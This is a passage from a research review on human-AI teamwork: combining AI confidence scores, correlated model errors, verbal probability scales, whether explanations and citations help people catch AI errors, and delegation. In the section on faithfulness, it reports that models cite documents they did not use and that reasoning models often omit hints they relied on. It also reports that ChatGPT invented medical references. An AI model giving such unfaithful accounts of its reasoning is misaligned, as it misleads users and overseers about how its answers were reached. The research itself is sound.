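The designer fits k, u and v on the disagreements and separately estimates the chance that neither answer is right. The screen could then show 62% for A, 12% for B and 26% for neither, so the user would also know when to look for a third answer.

This approach needs more data. If two AIs disagree on a fifth of questions, 420 test questions yield only 84 disagreements, enough to estimate A's 62% to within about 10 points. Eight AIs make 28 possible pairs, so a tournament that lets teams choose any two AIs would need a reliable estimate for each pair.

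### What no rule for combining scores can guarantee

Designers can't safely avoid this work by using a general rule, such as following the more confident AI. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study rules for combining the probabilities that two or more calibrated predictors, which can be people or AIs, give for yes/no questions. These rules use only the probabilities and always give the same answer for the same probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate predictor. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same predictor, except possibly when another is completely certain.

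The theorem rules out guarantees for averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote or following the most confident predictor. A made-up set of 150 yes/no questions shows how the last method can fail.

| Questions | A's confidence | B's confidence | Same answer? | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | Yes | 90 | 90 |
| 40 | 80% | 80% | Yes | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | No | 0 | 10 |
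| 10 | 80% | 90% | No | 10 | 0 |

Suppose two AIs, A and B, answer the same 150 questions. Each gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 90 right, and gives 50 at 80% and gets 40 right. Both are therefore calibrated, and each scores 130. Following the more confident AI on each question scores only 120, worse than using either alone, because the more confident AI is wrong every time they disagree. Averaging their probabilities gives the same result. A designer with data on past disagreements would follow the less confident AI and score 140.

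Because A is calibrated, it is right on 90% of all the answers it gives at 90% confidence, but not necessarily on 90% of those where B disagrees. The only exception is 100% confidence, since a calibrated predictor is never wrong at that level. Peng and colleagues suggest that one partner could therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that averaging or voting usually fails. Both can work well when predictors make independent errors, and a rule learned from predictors' past answers to the same questions can work even when their errors are not independent. Quiz teams could also use the answers themselves and the explanations, which the theorem does not cover.

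A related problem arises when software combines a person's answer with an AI's probabilities. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the person typically gives only an answer, so the software cannot distinguish a confident "cat" from a guess. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, combining the two this way loses the person's own calibration. One common method also treats the person and the AI as independent sources. When both had looked at the same photographs, this method counted their shared evidence twice, and the best-calibrated AI never produced the best combined predictions. It did produce them when it saw images of skin lesions and a simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

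Software can assign each case to either the person or the AI, which avoids combining their judgments, but it then has to identify where each is better. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it can't fully do this when the person relies on information the software doesn't have, such as what a patient said in the consulting room.

### When is agreement between AIs evidence?

In the example of A and B, the answers they agreed on were right 97% of the time. Quiz players take agreement seriously. Gor and colleagues report that teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, and 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right.

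How much agreement is worth depends on two things: how often both AIs are wrong on the same question, and how often they then choose the same wrong answer. If R is the share of questions both get right, W the share both get wrong, and s the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, then

P(right | they agree) = R / (R + W × s)

In the table below, each AI is right on 70% of multiple-choice questions with four options. The first row assumes independent errors.

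| Both right (R) | Both wrong (W) | Same wrong answer (s) | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 9% | 33% | 94% |
| 49% | 9% | 60% | 90% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 83% |
| 60% | 20% | 87% | 78% |

The higher values of s come from real models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A team that picks the two best AIs may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

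The 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since the vote also counted weaker models' answers equally.

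Recent models from different companies also tend to get the same questions wrong. Sánchez compared which questions models from six companies answered correctly and found an average correlation of 0.43. This fell to 0.21 after a provisional regrading, perhaps because a grader that rejects an unusual but correct format can mark several models wrong at once. The correlation was positive both times, but its size is uncertain because there were only 41 questions.

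Agreement between AIs is stronger evidence when a question has many plausible wrong answers, as most quiz questions do, because two AIs are less likely to choose the same wrong answer by chance. It is also stronger when the AIs draw on different sources. Voting among samples from one model is a weak check because every sample shares that model's misconceptions. A particular pair's accuracy on the held-out questions where its answers matched shows how reliable its agreement is.

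### Fixed verbal scales

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts needed a common scale long before chatbots existed. Their institutions defined words such as "likely" so that different authors would use them the same way. The table compares the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with the one in Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
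|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Each scale makes the writers who use it more consistent, but the two scales define the same words differently. An 85% chance is "very likely" to an intelligence analyst and only "likely" to a climate scientist, so AIs using different scales would be as hard to compare as AIs with different raw scores.

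Readers also interpret the same words differently. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, wrote in 1964 about an official estimate that had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but his colleagues' interpretations ranged from 20% to 80%. Fixed definitions only partly solve this. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Readers tended to place the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean well under 90%. Their interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

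A designer who prefers words should therefore print the range too, and choose the word after correcting for disagreement. On the US intelligence scale, 90% and 80% can both count as "very likely", while 62% is "likely" and 12% is "very unlikely".

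## Do explanations that cite the input help people catch errors?

When two AIs disagree and their confidence scores do not show which one to believe, a user can still read their explanations. Gor and colleagues recommend explanations that cite something visible in the question, but their tournament gave only weak evidence that such citations help people reject a wrong answer. In experiments, pointing to the evidence helped people catch errors in some settings and led them to miss more errors in others.

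*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an influential early study, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants so that each could help the other. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not increase that gain.

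An AI that explains every answer also produces arguments for its wrong answers, and a language model can make these as fluent as its arguments for correct ones.

### Checking has to cost less than starting again

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose a quiz question mentions that a composer's husband founded a music journal, and an AI answers "Clara Schumann". The AI could explain that the question mentions the journal and that Robert Schumann founded one. A player can quickly find that clue in the question and then has only one fact to confirm. The AI could instead explain that the clues suggest a leading pianist of the Romantic period. That sounds knowledgeable, but a player could check it only by working out the answer independently.

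Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a cost-benefit account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people who ignore explanations are often making a reasonable choice about where to spend effort. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

q × d × L > t

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking exposes the error, L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and t is the cost of checking. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, and each accepted error wastes ten minutes, then a check is worth up to 48 seconds. Finding a quoted clue takes less time than that, but reading a long article takes more. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, a check is worth less than five seconds, so users of a very accurate AI will rarely find an explanation worth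 reading unless errors are expensive.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. On the hardest mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, because following a route the AI had marked was much easier than solving the maze. Explanations made no clear difference on easier mazes. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money participants could earn.

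Explanations work unusually well for mazes, because a marked route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. No explanation can prove that a borrower will default next year. Fok and Weld think most decisions are more like predicting a default than solving a maze, which would account for how rarely explanations produce complementary performance.

### Links to sources reduced over-reliance

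Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer without being asked, and many also add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of the details from those of the links. They asked 308 American adults to answer eight difficult two-choice questions with help from an AI called "Theta", which was right half the time. Each participant saw both right and wrong answers with an explanation of up to 180 words, with three links, with both, and with neither.

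| What came with the AI's answer | Participants right when the AI was right | Participants right when the AI was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with the AI whether its answer was right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had also found. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. When participants saw both explanations and sources, most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

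The low figures for wrong answers overstate the AI's influence. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of an earlier group could answer, and participants did not first answer on their own, so the figures include mistakes they would have made without the AI.

The best display also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a better AI, showing both an explanation and sources would produce more right answers than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, participants would score 74% with both and 69% with sources alone. But they would still miss more of the AI's errors with both, so a designer who looks only at total accuracy could choose the display that is worse at exposing mistakes.

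Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and sources were clicked in 318 of 1,232 cases. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. Clicking may not explain this difference, because participants chose whether to click and more careful people may click more. On the cost-benefit account, participants had little reason to click, because clicking was associated with about one extra minute per question and everyone received $3.75 regardless of how many questions they got right.

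Explanations sometimes helped when they contained a visible flaw. One of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants who saw one of the three were right 30% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw a consistent explanation of a wrong answer. Even so, 70% of those who saw a contradictory explanation agreed with the AI. The contradictions arose by chance on only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

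### Do people trust citations they have not opened?

If people rarely open links, a citation may reassure them even though they learn nothing from it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and others saw five. For part of the group, the researchers used random citations taken from questions that earlier participants had asked.

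Answers without citations had an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for those with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, relevant citations raised ratings by 0.39 points, and answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones.

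Ding and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that even random citations increase trust. Together, the two effects leave trust only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with no citations. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the standard error of that difference is about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person contributed ten ratings. There is clearer evidence that people noticed, at least slightly, when citations were irrelevant.

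Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 10%. "Checking" meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, which shows the website cited but not whether the page supports the answer. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73). People also gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

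The researchers did not record whether the chatbot's answers were right, so the higher trust may have been justified. The experiment shows that people can take a citation as a sign of quality without ever using it to check the answer.

### Highlighted facts made wrong answers look right

When an explanation cites the question itself, readers don't need to open a link to check it. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called highlighted chain of thought. A language model first copies the question and puts tags around the facts needed to answer it. It then writes its reasoning step by step and tags the places where it uses each fact. The interface shows matching tags in the same colour, so a reader can trace a number in the solution back to the question.

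The researchers tested the highlights on 63 students, who judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Half of the 120 answers were wrong. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned students to see either the highlighted version or the same text without colours.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
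| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlights saved time and made students more likely to accept right answers, but students missed 45% of the errors with highlights, compared with 28% without them. Judging by how much scores varied between students, the increase in missed errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase in accepted right answers could be.

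Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve users' overall accuracy in practice, because AIs are usually right far more than half the time. The table shows the effect for an AI that is right on 900 of 1,000 answers. Students would reject about 140 right answers with highlights and 191 without them, but they would accept about 45 errors with highlights and 28 without. Leaving aside the time saved, the highlights would be worthwhile only if accepting an error did less than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. That may be true for homework but is unlikely for a drug dose.

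The highlights probably misled students because they show where each number came from but not what the AI did with it. If 12 pens cost $3 each and the shop takes $5 off the total, the price is $31. A solution that adds the $5 gives $41, yet every number it uses matches a fact in the question. A student who sees three matching colours may stop before noticing the plus sign. Students with highlights also spent a quarter less time on each answer, which supports this explanation.

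Asking a model to tag facts can still make it more accurate. Across five models from 2024, it raised average accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on most types of task. The average gain was 11 points on puzzles and mathematics problems that the testers had altered so that familiar solutions would fail, because the models more often detected the altered condition. A designer could ask the AI to tag the facts and then hide the colours from users, though this experiment did not test how that combination would affect a team.

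### Passages from the source, or an explanation of them?

An interface can show people the evidence instead of describing it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check answers that an AI had extracted from news articles about endangered animals. They randomly assigned participants to see the full article, three paragraphs from it, or an explanation written by a language model. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

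Both shortcuts were faster than searching the full article. People who saw the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full text, but people who saw the explanation accepted more answers and were less likely to catch the errors.

One article reported that leaving food out for predators cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22% for the capercaillie, a large grouse. Some participants saw a false version that gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Anyone who reads the paragraph with the real figures can see that this version is wrong. An explanation written by a model adds another text for the reader to get through before reaching those figures.

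The way the researchers produced the two kinds of help also explains the result. A search program chose paragraphs by how many important words they shared with the question and the AI's answer, regardless of whether they supported that answer. The researchers told the language model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations, but the group that read the model's explanations still missed more errors. A model told to look for contradictions might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

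Short passages can also leave out part of the evidence. An answer that lists several threats to an animal may draw on paragraphs from all over the article, and three paragraphs can leave some of the threats out. Irons and colleagues found preliminary evidence that people relied on the AI less appropriately when answers were complex, and they suggest sending users to the full source in those cases. The errors in the study were also artificial, because the AI's original answers were all accurate and the researchers had to ask the model for "plausible but incorrect" ones. Real errors, such as a correct figure attached to the wrong year, could be harder to spot.

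### Explanations helped with verbal problems but not with visual ones

The same kind of explanation can be useless for one task and valuable for another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first had 27 students solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Each student answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer after seeing each.

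| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer increased only the students' accuracy, and the explanation increased only their confidence. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy from the explanation, but the results show no sign of one. An interface team that measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanations worked.

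Half of the explanations were written, and the other half were heatmaps, which cite the input most literally. To make a heatmap, software covered one small square of the puzzle at a time across the whole image, measured how much the AI's score for its chosen answer changed, and coloured the areas where the score changed most. In a second experiment, with 100 students in five groups, those who saw heatmaps or written explanations were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer. A heatmap shows a student where to look but not what rule connects the shapes, so the student still has to solve the puzzle.

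The results were very different when 80 students answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of ten.

| What came with the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Its probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
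| An explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the AI's own explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. This is the strongest evidence here that an explanation can help people do both, but each group had only 20 students, and those who saw the explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

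A plausible reason is that explanations of LSAT questions are easier to check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, in words, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the written explanation back into shapes. But the two experiments also used different models and different people, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause. The quality of the explanations must matter too, since the expert explanations, taken from the study by Bansal and colleagues, helped much less on the same questions.

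### More doubt without more editing

An interface can make people more sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers. The tool splits the model's answer into claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the papers. Users can see which of the answer's claims have no match and which relevant points from the papers it left out.

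The researchers compared PaperTrail with ordinary citations, which let readers click on a sentence to see the passage it came from. At NASA, 26 researchers used both tools to edit AI-drafted texts of about 300 words. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 on a scale of 1 to 7) than with ordinary citations (4.22). But they relied on it about as much, as measured by how much of the draft they left unchanged (0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, where 1 means no edits).

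Time was probably one reason. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, the software responded slowly, and participants rated PaperTrail as harder to use. More than half mentioned time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The tool showed people what to doubt, but they still had to read part of a technical paper to resolve each doubt.

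The reliance measure may also have missed useful corrections, because it counts how many words a person changed, not which ones. Someone who corrected three false figures in a draft with 150 content words would score 0.98, almost the same as someone who changed nothing. Someone who rewrote the whole text in their own style but kept every error would appear to rely very little on the AI. The experiment therefore shows that people did not edit more, but it does not show whether they caught more errors.

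Martin-Boyle and colleagues also tested how well their software finds claims. It found 62% of the listed claims in one test set and 88% in another. Any such tool will sometimes mark a supported claim as unsupported, and users may learn to ignore its warnings, as operators do with false alarms.

### What "grounded" can mean

The word "grounded" can refer to three different properties of an explanation, and each needs its own test. Designers often apply the word to any explanation that contains a citation.

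| Property | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The cited passage exists | Open the link, or search the question for the quoted words |
| The passage supports the claim | Read the passage and ask whether the claim follows from it |
| The passage played a part in producing the answer | Remove or change the passage and see whether the answer changes |

Software can easily ensure that quotations from the user's own input are real by comparing the quoted words with the text and blocking any quotation that does not match. Links are less reliable. Kim and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that ChatGPT had invented medical references.

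Citations in AI answers often fail to support the claims they are attached to. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that about a quarter of the citations in four AI search engines did not support their sentence, and that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, its sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements. Nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) reported serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers to questions about the news.

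These figures come from systems from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The studies also measure different things, so their figures can't be used to show a trend. Still, users cannot assume that a page supports a claim just because the link is real and the page is relevant. They are also unlikely to notice when it doesn't, since readers in the experiments above opened or inspected between a tenth and a quarter of the citations.

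Researchers call the third property faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* contrasts it with plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent to people) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If an AI still answers "Clara Schumann" with the same confidence after someone deletes the clue about the music journal, that clue may have had little effect on the answer, even if it supports the answer well. The test is not conclusive, because another clue might have been enough by itself.

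Language models often give explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model had actually used the documents it cited. For up to 57% of citations it had not, apparently because it had settled on a statement first and then found a document to attach to it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

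Whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer matters less for catching errors than one might expect. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote the answers and explanations, and the researchers then added links found by a different system, Perplexity. These sources helped people reject wrong answers even though ChatGPT had not used them. The heatmaps, by contrast, directly measured which parts of the image affected the AI's score, but did not help people judge its answer. To decide whether to accept a single answer, people need evidence about the question, whether or not the AI used it.

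Faithfulness matters when people use an explanation to predict what the AI will do next. Suppose an AI names Clara Schumann whenever a question mentions a female composer, but cites the clue about the journal. A player who believes the explanation will expect the AI to handle clues about music journals well, and may let it answer the next one alone. Many users read explanations this way. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answer. One said that a citation "kind of implies" that the information came from that source.

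### Choosing when to explain

If an explanation helps with some answers and misleads with others, an interface could show it selectively. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) tried this on quiz questions in *Learning to Explain Selectively*. For each decision, their software chose one explanation from a set of candidates, then used the player's result to improve later choices. Selective explanations improved the performance of both quiz experts and crowdworkers.

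This method needs quick feedback, which is available in quizzes but often not in hospitals. Software that used clinicians' satisfaction instead could learn to please them without improving their decisions. Feng and Boyd-Graber also trained their software to improve overall performance, which can rise when people accept more right answers, even if they catch no more errors. A designer who cares most about catching errors would have to give that more weight in training.

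A simpler rule could use the AI's calibrated confidence to decide when to highlight facts. According to Nguyen and colleagues' results, highlights improve users' total accuracy only if the AI's answer has more than about a 75% chance of being right. An interface could show highlights above that level and plain reasoning below it, so that the most doubtful answers don't get the most persuasive display. The threshold should be higher where missing an error does more harm than rejecting a right answer. Nobody has tested this rule, and users might come to treat missing highlights as a warning, which would change how they respond to both displays.

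### When pointing to the input helps

Explanations that cite the input are most likely to help when the input contains enough information to answer the question and the user can see how the evidence supports the answer. LSAT questions met both conditions, and so did the articles about endangered animals when the answer was simple. Many quiz questions meet only the first condition for some players. For example, a clue about a music journal identifies the composer only for a player who can quickly recall who founded it. Pointing to the clue may help an expert who overlooked it but only reassure a novice.

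The interface should also direct attention to the step where the error could be. For the price of the pens, that step is the plus sign, so a display could show "36 + 5" beside the words "takes $5 off". For an extracted fact, it could show the AI's figure beside the figure in the passage. The user can then compare the two in a few seconds, whereas a coloured number or a link leaves them to work out what to compare.

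People need a reason to check, even when checking takes little effort. The online participants who ignored the links gained nothing from being right, and the NASA researchers had little time to act on their doubts. A company that adds citations to a tool but measures its staff only on how many cases they finish should expect similar behaviour. If nobody has time to check, the citations may do little more than make the answers look more reliable, and it would be safer to have software or a second reviewer check them first.

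## Do people benefit from choosing when the AI takes part?

People who have no time to check an AI's answers can still turn it off for questions it tends to get wrong. Gor and colleagues recommend switches that let people do this by topic or difficulty. A topic switch improves decisions only if the AI is better on some topics, the person is better on others, and the person knows which topics are which. In experiments, people often don't know this, and they like having control whether or not it helps them.

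Players in the quiz tournament could only mute an AI for the rest of a game, so the tournament did not test topic switches. Muting rates ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the theme of the round, which Gor and colleagues see as a sign that players chose deliberately. They acknowledge that players might have behaved differently if they could have quickly unmuted the AI.

### Who decides, and what the switch turns off

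In an adaptable system, the user sets how much the AI does. In an adaptive system, the software adjusts this based on its estimate of what the user needs. Wu, Tang and Ericson (2025), in *Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, describe two arrangements in between: the user decides with recommendations from the system, or the system decides and the user can override it.

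A switch for the AI can cover the whole product, one topic or a single case. It can stop the AI from acting but still allow suggestions, or stop suggestions but still let the AI answer when someone asks.

Engineers have long described such differences as levels of automation. The table shortens the ten-point scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

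| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2–4 | Offers every option, a few options or a single suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request or only when its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

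They applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A radiology program might mark suspicious areas on every scan automatically but leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Muting an AI in the tournament likewise stopped it from acting on its own, but it could still give advice.

### When a topic switch pays

Suppose a quiz has 50 science questions and 50 music questions, and either the person or the AI answers each one. The person is right on 50% of the science questions and 80% of the music questions. The AI is right on 90% of the science questions and 60% of the music questions.

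| Setting | Science right | Music right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI always off | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| AI always on | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| AI on for science only | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| AI on for music only | 25 | 30 | 55 |

A person who chooses the right setting for every topic scores 10 points more than the better fixed setting, and one who chooses the wrong setting every time scores 20 fewer. If the person chooses correctly for each topic with probability q, their expected score is 55 + 30q, so they need to be right more than two thirds of the time to beat an AI that is always on.

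In general, a correctly used switch beats the better fixed setting by the smaller of two amounts: what the AI adds on topics where it is better, and what the person adds on topics where they are better. Here those amounts are 20 and 10, so the gain is 10. If the AI is better on every topic, the second amount is zero, so a switch cannot improve results and may worsen them.

This also means that a good setting can become a bad one when the AI is updated. If a new version gets 90% of music questions right, a user who leaves the AI on for everything scores 90. Someone who keeps it off for music still scores 85 and may never notice the improvement, because they no longer see the AI's answers on music. A product could avoid this by asking users to review their settings after a major update.

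Turning the AI off for music may also go too far, because even a weak AI's advice can help. If the person's mistakes and the original AI's are independent, the AI will be right on 6 of the 10 music questions the person gets wrong, and wrong on 16 of the 40 they get right. At the rates in this report's first example (30% under-reliance and 20% over-reliance), the person would gain about 4 correct answers from the advice and lose about 3. If over-reliance rose to 30%, they would lose about 5 and do better without the advice. The best setting therefore depends on both the AI's accuracy and how well the person judges its answers.

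### How well do people delegate single cases?

Letting people choose case by case whether the AI takes part could help more than letting them choose by topic, but it requires more knowledge. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested case-by-case choice with 449 online workers, who earned five cents for each image they classified correctly. Each worker saw 100 pictures of animals and everyday objects and chose from ten labels.

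One group of people worked alone. People in another group knew the AI's overall accuracy and could click a button to delegate any picture to it without seeing its answer. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the AI delegated to people instead. It would handle a picture itself when its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and pass the picture to a person otherwise.

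| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, delegating to people | 87.0% |

The option to delegate did not significantly improve people's accuracy, and they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated, the team did much better than either the people or the AI alone. Always picking whoever was right would have given about 90% accuracy, so the AI's simple rule for delegating achieved more than three quarters of the possible improvement over its own score. Only three of the 146 human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

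People delegated too few pictures, and often the wrong ones. Among pictures that at least 70% of people got right, the delegation rate rose with difficulty, from about 2% for the easiest to about 18%. For all harder pictures, it stayed near 18%. Someone who knew when they were likely to be wrong would have delegated most of those harder pictures.

Fügener and colleagues then tested whether a better strategy would help. In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate unless their certainty was 4, and the software applied that rule automatically for another group. Compared with letting people delegate as they liked, advice raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and enforcement raised it by 2.7 points, which was barely significant. Neither group did significantly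 better than the AI alone.

The researchers conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what they know. That may be only part of the explanation, because people were more accurate when they were more certain. In the group without advice, they were right on 43% of the pictures they kept at the lowest certainty and 87% at the highest. If people in the enforced group were also about 87% accurate on the pictures they kept, the AI must have been about as accurate on those same pictures, since the team scored roughly the same as the AI overall. That would mean people were certain mainly when the AI would have been right too. To delegate well, people need to know whether they are more likely to be right than the AI, and they can't judge that from their certainty about their own answer.

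The results for delegation by the AI have limits. The researchers paired people with the AI after the experiment, so everyone had classified all 100 pictures. Someone who receives only the cases an AI finds hard may tire or lose practice with ordinary ones. The AI's confidence was also unusually reliable, averaging 76.9% while its accuracy was 77%. The pictures came from the same collection as its training data, and with unfamiliar ones it might keep cases it should give to a person.

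The published version of the study, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, also concludes that teams improve when the AI delegates but not when people do. *Enhancing AI Use*, a later study of delegation, describes the problem as people delegating too rarely or choosing the wrong tasks. It tests whether people delegate better when they have other information about the AI, such as how certain it is about a case before they hand it over.

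The quiz players had an easier decision because they chose whether to mute an AI for the rest of a game, not whether it should answer a particular question, and they saw its results as they played. Eight of nine teams gained points by muting it, even though they timed it poorly. Letting people switch an AI off for the rest of a task, with quick feedback on its performance, may therefore work better than the experiments on single cases suggest, but nobody has compared this directly with choosing case by case.

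### Do users know where the AI is good?

A topic switch requires people to form a separate opinion of the AI for each topic. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how well people do this. They gave 240 American adults three tasks with the same simulated assistant, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

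Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. When their estimate of its accuracy at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next task was about 3 points higher. Someone who left the picture questions thinking the AI was 85% accurate would start the travel-planning task with an estimate about 15 points higher than someone who left the grammar task at 35%, though the AI's travel plans were equally good for both.

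Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, since the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the others. In everyday use, some carry-over makes sense, because an AI that is good at one kind of writing is often good at another. The correlation may also partly reflect people's general optimism about AI. It weakened but remained clear when the analysis accounted for each person's usual level of trust.

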